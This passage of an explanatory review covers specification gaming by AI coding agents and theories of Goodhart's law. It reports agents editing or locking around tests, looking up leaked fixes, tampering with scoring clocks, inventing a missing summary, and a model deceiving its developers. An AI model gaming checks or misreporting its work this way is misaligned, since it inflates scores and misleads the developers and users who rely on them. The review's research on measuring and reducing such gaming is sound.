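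Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mainly on worked examples, exploited 0.6% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained through reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9%. Their training after the base model differed throughout, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the counts may be small. If 13.9% means 25 exploits, then 0.6% means one, and one more exploit by DeepSeek-V3 would halve the ratio.

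None of these comparisons shows whether gaming held back the models' programming skill. To find out, researchers would need to train the same model twice, once on tests with loopholes and once on tests without them, and compare how well the two versions program.

According to Thaman's review of earlier research, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on many harmless exploits, and the models then exploited new tasks and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found that a model that had learned to exploit coding tasks sometimes deceived its developers about its aims and behaved in ways that resembled sabotage. Some countermeasures reduced this behavior.

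Giving a model more time to reason has a smaller effect. All six models tested in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning, so a little reasoning may make some models less likely to game.

### Harder and longer tasks

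Agents tend to game more when tasks are harder to complete honestly. The long programs in *SpecBench* and the bug fixes in *ImpossibleBench* are two examples. Thaman found a similar pattern in chains of five tasks, where the average exploit rate was 8.1% for full-sized tasks and 2.3% for small ones. Some models that rarely took shortcuts on standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. Thaman concludes that these models' training may suppress gaming only while an honest solution is manageable.

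Easy problems can produce more gaming than hard ones. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, the easy coding problems had one of the highest average rates of gaming of any setting. To pass, a model had to satisfy several correct tests as well as the faulty one, so a model that couldn't solve a hard problem would fail even if it was willing to cheat. Researchers who count only successful exploits will therefore miss some attempts by weaker models.

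### Instructions, exits and locked tests

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce gaming on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | bug fixes | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | bug fixes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for a human | bug fixes | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
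| A way to stop and ask for a human | bug fixes | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told agents to follow the written task and pass all the tests, but they couldn't do both. GPT-5 and o3 still gamed more than 85% of the short problems when the instructions no longer mentioned passing the tests, so that contradiction alone can't explain the high rates. Telling agents to stop and report a faulty test did reduce gaming.

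On the bug-fixing tasks, the same advice had little effect until agents could act on it. The harness originally gave feedback after each failure and required a fixed number of turns, so it would prompt an agent to continue even if the agent had correctly stopped. Once agents could end the session by calling for a human, OpenAI's models usually stopped gaming, but Claude Opus 4.1's behavior changed much less. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* similarly reports that permission to give up greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's models and Grok, but had little effect on the other models or slightly increased their gaming.

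Forbidding a particular exploit also helps. It nearly eliminated invalid sales in the sales setting but had less effect on the coding problems. Developers can't rely on this, because they would have to know about every exploit in advance.

They can also restrict what the agent can do. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, gaming fell almost to zero, but agents solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of that performance. This helped most against models that cheat by editing tests, and it left other ways of cheating available. In Thaman's experiment, closing loopholes such as the misplaced answer file cut exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, without reducing the number of correct solutions. That implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

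### Auditing ordinary benchmark runs

An experiment designed to encourage gaming can show what makes it more or less likely, but the rates depend on how the researchers designed the tasks. GPT-5's 76% pass rate on impossible tasks doesn't mean that three-quarters of its ordinary passes are false. An audit examines how an agent earned each pass in the kind of run that produces published scores, so it can estimate how much gaming inflates those scores. However, auditors have to decide what counts as gaming, whereas any pass on an impossible task counts.

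METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that models had gamed its evaluations. According to Zhong and colleagues, o3 and other leading models had used increasingly sophisticated methods, including tampering with the clock used for scoring. Gui adds that some models found leaked solutions or copied the grader's answers.

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, measured how much such behaviour changes benchmark scores. They ran three open models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench in nine programming languages, and 113 from DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of long, original tasks. Each model attempted every task three times. Language models then read the full record of each run and voted on whether the agent had looked for the solution and whether finding it had helped. The researchers also repeated the runs but told the models to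 work out the solution independently, without looking up later versions of the project or reproducing memorised code.

The table gives results for agents with internet access. Ludwig and colleagues report successful shortcuts as a share of all runs, and dividing that share by the pass rate gives the share of passes that used a shortcut.

| Benchmark and model | Usual pass rate | Share of passes that used a shortcut | Pass rate when told to work independently |
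|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% | 44% | 73.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: GLM 5.3 Flash | 87.7% | 73% | 75.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 89.6% | 80% | 76.9% |
| DeepSWE: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.5% | 17% | 44.5% |
| DeepSWE: GLM 5.3 Flash | 65.5% | 5% | 59.9% |
| DeepSWE: Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 62.2% | 6% | 59.9% |

Qwen used a shortcut in four-fifths of its passes on SWE-bench Multilingual. Under the stricter instruction, its pass rate fell only to 77%. It would have fallen to about 18% if Qwen had been unable to solve any of those tasks honestly, so most of the time the agent had looked up an answer that it could have worked out. Shortcuts inflated the three models' scores by about 7 to 13 points, which is much less than the share of passes that used one suggests, but enough to affect comparisons. Qwen's lead over DeepSeek shrank from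 9 points to 3.5.

Cutting off the internet without changing the instructions gave similar pass rates, between 71% and 77%, which supports these corrected scores. The corrected scores may still be somewhat high, because between 3% and 6% of runs under the stricter instruction passed with a detected shortcut, and a model may reproduce a fix from its training data without leaving any sign.

On DeepSWE, agents tried to find the answer in more than half of the runs but seldom succeeded, presumably because the tasks are original and there is less to copy. Pass rates changed little. GLM's fell by 5.6 points, but a shortcut had led to a pass in only 3.2% of runs, so chance probably accounts for some of the drop.

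The judges were the same three models that Ludwig and colleagues were auditing. Human reviewers agreed with the panel on 88% of attempts and 82% of successes, but they checked only Qwen's runs. Other AI judges have done worse. The language models that Zhong and colleagues asked to spot known cheating caught 86–89% of it on the short problems but only 42–65% on the bug fixes.

Some of the shortcuts may not have been misconduct. The usual instructions neither allowed nor forbade looking up a solution, and programmers often search for an existing fix. When the instructions explained what the benchmark was for and ruled out looking up solutions, attempts to do so on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 61–90% of runs to 10–14%, so the models mostly complied.

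### Looking for answers that aren't there

Gui removed the answers altogether. Nine models each attempted 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, three times per task, with no internet access and no record of later changes. They could read files but not alter them. Gui chose tasks that an agent solved only some of the time, and took them from a private collection to avoid overlap with public benchmarks.

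Nearly every model searched for the solution anyway. Agents usually began with an honest attempt and started searching when they got stuck, first in the project's history, then in its underlying storage, then across the whole computer. They rarely searched on the easier tasks. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that its builders might have left the fix behind. It found nothing and went back to planning its own repair.

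Gui argues that models learned this habit from training tasks that leaked their answers. That would fit the evidence on reinforcement learning and explain why agents keep searching where it never works. But the records cover only the finished models' behavior, not how they learned it. The experiment gives no corrected scores because the agents found nothing that could have raised their scores.

Gui mentions an analysis by Cursor, which makes a code editor. The analysis found that one leading model had retrieved the existing fix in most of its successful runs. The model's score fell substantially once Cursor blocked its access to the project's history and the web.

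### Do newer models game less?

Anthropic's models seem to have improved. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gamed the benchmark less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits in Thaman's experiment, and Gui recorded none by Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 inspected the computer's installed software in one task, but this was ordinary work because the task was to repair a fault in how a program was built.

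Progress is less evident elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues found smaller improvements among OpenAI's models, and more capable models generally had higher rates. The models that Ludwig and colleagues caught taking shortcuts were recent, as were several that searched for missing answers in Gui's experiment, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. Gui did not test any of OpenAI's models because they didn't work with the harness. Newer models are therefore not necessarily more honest, and much seems to depend on how their developers trained them.

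### Benchmark scores and real work

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models available in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI gave these two and four other models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against what it expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on an index that Epoch compiles from benchmark results.

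Models with equal index scores can have different strengths, so OpenAI's model may not have gamed the benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the previous versions of both models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but the Claude model led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A model that is especially good at mathematics could do well on the index, but that skill might help it little when designing a chart.

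The two kinds of task also require different things. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round models did better at clearly defined tasks than at those requiring judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment produced no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. This was bad research, but not an attempt to exploit the grading. However, Hong and colleagues say that developers sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks, much as schools teach to a test, so gaming could account for some of the difference.

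Comparing gains, as Klein and colleagues did in Texas, makes the result look more suspicious. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65% on Epoch's work tasks. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with it. Both companies' models had improved considerably on benchmarks, but only Anthropic's had improved on the work tasks. However, the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few of them could move the average a lot. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare because Epoch revises the set, and it dropped a basic chart task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

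To show that a model had gamed the index, someone would need evidence like that of Ludwig and colleagues: records of the agent finding the answers, and a drop in its benchmark score when it can no longer use them.

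## What the cases share and where they differ

A typist who hits random keys, a teacher who fills in pupils' answers and a coding agent that edits its own tests all get high scores without producing what the score's designer wanted. Researchers have tried to explain such cases with a short list of causes or a single theory. Their critics doubt that the cases share much beyond the outcome.

### Four Goodhart effects

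Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "Goodhart effect" whenever optimisation breaks down the statistical relationship between a score and its goal. They describe four such effects, which often occur together.

The *regressional* effect comes from random error. With any inexact measure, selecting the highest scores also selects for luck, as when an employer hires the fastest of many typists. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, points out that this looks like the easiest effect to beat. An employer who knows how noisy the test is can correct for luck.

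The *extremal* effect occurs when very high scores arise in conditions where the usual relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is faster than it can handle, so its readings no longer match the damage the wind does. Robert Feldt's evolved braking programs exploited a similar fault in their simulator, which sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero. Because the change is sudden, this effect is harder to anticipate than ordinary bad luck.

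The *causal* effect occurs when the person using a measure breaks its connection to the goal by changing the measure or something that links the two. The number of mistakes left in a text usually reflects how accurately someone types. The teachers in Gibbs's experiment weakened that link, without any cheating, by making students erase every mistake.

The *adversarial* effect requires somebody whose aims differ from those of the person using the measure, such as the Chicago teachers who changed pupils' answers. If a teacher were using the marks to make decisions, Manheim and Garrabrant would classify the same act as a causal effect, because the teacher would be spoiling their own measure.

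A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the regressional effect has nothing to do with Goodhart's law. A coach who picks basketball players by height won't get the best player, but if taller players are better on average, height is still as good a guide as before. The typing example shows why people disagree about this, because selecting high scorers lowers the correlation between score and true speed without changing how much true speed rises with score. If half the variation in scores is luck, the correlation is about 0.7 among all typists but only about 0.3 among those who score above 80, whose scores vary much less. Yet in both groups, ten extra words a minute on the test predict five extra words a minute of true speed.

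The post also calls the adversarial category too broad. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already described the category in their paper as less clear than the others, and that failures involving several agents are the same kinds that occur with a single agent, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

Learning machines are hard to classify. The boat-racing agent was trained only to score points, so it was hardly an adversary. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their language models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail once models could do so. That warning matters more now that coding agents look for the grader's files.

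### One theory for all of them

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the cobra effect all describe one phenomenon, which it calls proxy failure. In this account, a *regulator* rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy for its goal. The regulator could be a government, a market or part of a brain, and the agents could be teachers, companies or competing habits.

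For pressure towards failure to arise, the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be many ways to raise it that partly bypass the goal. In typing, practice improves both the speed and the text, proofreading improves only the text, and hitting random keys improves only the speed. A reward for speed therefore encourages random typing and discourages proofreading. John and colleagues add that actions which raise only the proxy often seem to take the agent less effort.

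Regulators can rarely avoid the problem by rewarding the goal directly. The French authorities in Hanoi could not keep counting the city's living rats, and even with a perfect count they wouldn't have known whom to pay. Regulators also can't foresee every way of raising a score, and they usually need a single number to rank people or options consistently.

The theory doesn't require anyone to intend to cheat or to understand the system being exploited. John and colleagues apply it to addiction, in which a drug raises the dopamine signals that help the brain judge what is worth doing. The brain then values drug-taking more, even though the drug doesn't bring the benefits that usually accompany those signals.

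John and colleagues describe a pressure that other forces can resist. A company whose staff chase useless targets may go bankrupt, so it has a reason to fix the targets, but a public institution that faces no such threat may keep a bad one for decades. They expect failure to become more likely as the number of causal routes grows, but admit that nobody has rigorously tested this. Oliver Braganza, one of the four, argues in an earlier paper, *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, that people or groups will treat any proxy in a competitive social system as a target.

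John and colleagues also simplify the four Goodhart effects by treating the adversarial effect as a special case of the causal one, since both change how the score relates to the goal. In the regressional and extremal effects, that relationship does not change, but the optimiser moves to a part of it where the score is less reliable.

### Objections and replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 20 commentaries and a response. Jonathan Bartlett objected that it confuses two kinds of selection. People can choose an action because of what it will achieve later, whereas natural selection favours only traits that are already useful. John and colleagues replied that they meant only that the two processes have equivalent effects on a proxy. That is enough to explain why both can go wrong, but the difference matters when looking for a remedy, because a teacher might behave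 differently after hearing what a test is for, while an evolutionary search can't.

Bruce Burns, a psychologist, compared proxies with rules of thumb, such as one that lets doctors decide how to treat a heart attack patient by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. The rule is imperfect and there are several ways to get each answer, but it doesn't get worse with use. Burns attributed this to doctors and hospitals wanting much the same thing, and suggested that the remedy for a failing proxy may be to bring people's goals closer together rather than find a better proxy. John and colleagues agreed that shared goals help wherever they exist, but noted that some jobs won't get done without outside rewards. They also preferred to keep "proxy" for quantities that can be ranked, because a looser definition would lose the connection with the mathematics of optimisation.

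Mihnea Moldoveanu, who studies management, traced the problem to expertise. Employers hire people who know more about a task than the employers do, and those people can use that knowledge to exploit the pay scheme. Suppose a salesperson earns 10% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second and 20% on everything above that. A salesperson who spreads $4 million of sales evenly over the year earns $400,000 in commission, but one who closes them all in one quarter earns $650,000. John and colleagues accepted that these gaps in expertise matter, but pointed out that evolution and simple learning algorithms exploit proxies without any expertise.

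Other critics argued that measures often remain useful even when they are gamed. The ecologist Peter Nonacs gave the example of warning colours. Many harmless animals imitate the bright patterns of poisonous ones, so the signal is often false, but predators still heed it because attacking a poisonous animal could kill them. Keith Harris, also an ecologist, suggested that a costly signal stays reliable only while it is hard to fake. If animals find easier ways to produce the signal as quickly as they invest in it, the signal becomes inflated.

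John and colleagues already accept that some proxies stay informative while they inflate, and that others can't be faked. The results from English hospitals and Indian schools, where targets and bonuses seem to have brought real benefits, also fit a modest version of the theory. But because that version allows a measure either to fail or to remain useful, it explains little until it can predict which will happen.

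Goodhart's law has the same weakness when people quote it as a warning against all targets. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that Goodhart could hardly have opposed targets in general, given his job at the Bank of England. Another post on the same blog, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, restricts the law to intermediate measures. Someone who counts smallpox cases in order to reduce smallpox may count them badly, but that is a different problem. By the same distinction, waiting times are a direct measure and reading tests are an intermediate one, although officials can falsify direct measures too.

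*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines more exactly when Goodhart's law applies. In its "no Goodhart" case, the score and the goal stay positively correlated however high the score goes, and the goal approaches its maximum. In the strong case, the goal falls towards its minimum. Telling which case applies requires knowing how the goal behaves at scores nobody has reached yet.

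John and colleagues made a more practical distinction in their response to commentators, several of whom had sent examples of measures that were simply poor. A proxy failure is *open* if the measure is inadequate for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it, and *closed* if the measure gets worse because people pursue it. Florence Bailey's study, in which typing tests hardly predicted how employers rated their typists, looks like an open failure, while the Chicago test scores were a closed one. Relying more heavily on the measure may still help when the failure is open, but tends to make a closed failure worse.

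John and colleagues were less convincing about who decides what the goal is. Nonacs argued that a peahen who prefers an extravagant tail isn't making a mistake if her real goal is to have many grandchildren, since her sons will inherit the tail and attract mates. Tuomas Pernu, a philosopher, observed that an addiction is a success for the dopamine system. John and colleagues answered that no goal is the correct one and that failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent. But that means one can find proxy failure almost anywhere by choosing the goal afterwards. This is hardly a problem in typing, where people agree on the goal, but it is in Pan and colleagues' blood-sugar simulation, where patients and researchers might disagree.

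### The cases side by side

| Case | Who optimises | What the score omits | Knows the intended goal? | Can alter the measurement? | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random typing | typist | mistakes | yes | no | reading the text |
| Tutoring software | pupil | whether the pupil worked out the answer | yes | no | a later test without help |
| Changed answers in Chicago | teacher | who filled in the answers | yes | yes | a supervised retest |
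| School prizes in Kenya | teachers | skills outside the exam's format | yes | no | an exam without prizes (weak evidence) |
| English ambulance services | staff and managers | whether the recorded time is true | yes | yes | too many times just under the limit |
| Boat race | learning agent | finishing the race | no | no | watching the boat |
| Learned reward | language model in training | quality that the reward model misjudges | no sign of it | no | a larger model acting as judge |
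| Impossible tests | coding agent | whether the program follows the written task | yes, from the instructions | yes, unless researchers lock the tests | tests that no honest program can pass |
| Old bug fixes | coding agent | where the fix came from | only when told | no | records of each run, and a rerun under stricter rules |

A score can be gamed with or without knowledge of the goal. The boat agent had no knowledge of racing, while the Chicago teachers knew exactly what the tests were for. Until recently this difference separated machines from people, but coding agents can read their instructions and often describe the task correctly before exploiting the tests.

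Both people and machines can sometimes alter the measurement itself, and that affects which check will work. A second exam can expose a pupil who guessed, but investigators who suspect an ambulance service of inventing its times need records that the service doesn't control.

### Where people and software differ

Pupils who game their algebra lessons may need algebra next year, so they have some reason not to. A model in training has no comparable reason unless its developers build one into the reward. If it learns to exploit tests instead of writing better programs, the harm falls on its developers and users. They may change the training or choose another model, as a company might drop a target that was ruining it, but only if they notice the problem.

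People also have ideas about fair play. Many of Zhang and colleagues' volunteers corrected their typing even when the rules rewarded them for leaving errors in. In his commentary, the social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols describes an experiment in which people could earn money by misreporting a coin toss. They did so when the instructions seemed arbitrary, and stopped when the instructions were clear and the procedure was fair. The Chicago cheating shows that norms don't reliably prevent gaming, but because of them, how people see a target affects whether they game it.

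Language models may have picked up something similar from their training. When Ludwig and colleagues explained what a benchmark was for and told models not to look up solutions, the models tried to do so much less often. Older reward-driven agents couldn't have responded to an explanation because they couldn't read one.

Software can also try far more strategies than a person can. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a loophole. Someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a program that makes 100,000 is almost certain to. People partly make up for this by sharing what they find, as Duolingo users do with ways to earn points. But every copy of a trained model shares the same learned behavior, so a trick that raises the score in training can reach all the model's users at once.

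### Where the fault lies

Krakovna and colleagues blamed the reward when the Lego robot flipped its brick, and most designers would start by fixing the score. Manheim lists four ways a score can go wrong: the relevant data are hard to find, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, people misuse the correlation in ways that create bad incentives, or nobody is clear about the goal. Fernández-Dols thinks the last matters most. He argues that the problem lies in the goal rather than the measure, because no measure can capture an aim as abstract as justice. John and colleagues thought this went too far, since an imperfect measure can still move people towards an aim they will never fully reach.

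Several commentators recommended using more than one measure. Heather Browning and Walter Veit, who write about animal welfare, suggested choosing a few that capture different aspects of an animal's life instead of relying on stress hormones. John and colleagues agreed that this makes gaming harder, but warned that a regulator who combines the measures into one number has created another proxy. The biologist David Haig pointed out that vague criteria make it harder for candidates to cheat than clear ones do, but also make it easier for judges to be unfair.

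If no score is perfect, the problem may be pursuing it too hard. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes this argument about general-purpose AI. The errors in a score can grow along any dimension its designers left out, and nobody can observe in advance how large the rare errors will be. Developers therefore can't tell when further optimisation will start to do harm, and the paper concludes that they need a principled limit on optimisation itself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also urge caution, because an algorithm may change the environment it works in, so tests before its release can miss the harm.

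The curves that Gao and colleagues measured support the idea of a limit and show that researchers can sometimes predict the turning point, at least when a second model stands in for true quality. Without such a check, a developer who can't locate the turning point can't tell where to set the limit. Weaker rewards also have a drawback when the score is a reasonably good measure, as it was in India.

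A third view blames an optimiser that understands the request and ignores it. Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers, who study how people exploit loopholes, describe a child who is told to put a tablet down, lays it on the table and carries on watching. The parent's request was clear. Adding conditions won't stop a child who is determined to misunderstand, because each one offers another loophole, but saying "you know what I mean" might. They thought that appeal would be useless with a machine that only optimises a formula. John and colleagues agreed that Hanoi's rat breeders had understood the authorities well enough, and that appealing to common ground can help in such cases.

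Language models have made this view more plausible for machines. In one run reported in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles and found that the file for one of them was empty. After reading the grading program and seeing that it checked only the format, the model invented a summary of the missing article. A better grader would have caught this, but the model had enough information to know that nobody wanted a made-up summary. The paper also found that models mention such weaknesses in the grading more often after reinforcement learning. The results don't show whether models think about the weaknesses more or only write down more of what they think.

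The best evidence that the optimiser matters comes from giving different models the same tasks. In Thaman's experiment, some models took far more shortcuts than others, and neither the tasks nor the scoring can explain the difference. But a model's habits come largely from its training, which used other scores to shape its behaviour. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploits tests because doing so once earned it a reward, the score its developers used in training was flawed too. Repairing the score later may not remove the habit. The agents in Gui's experiment kept searching for leaked solutions when there were none.
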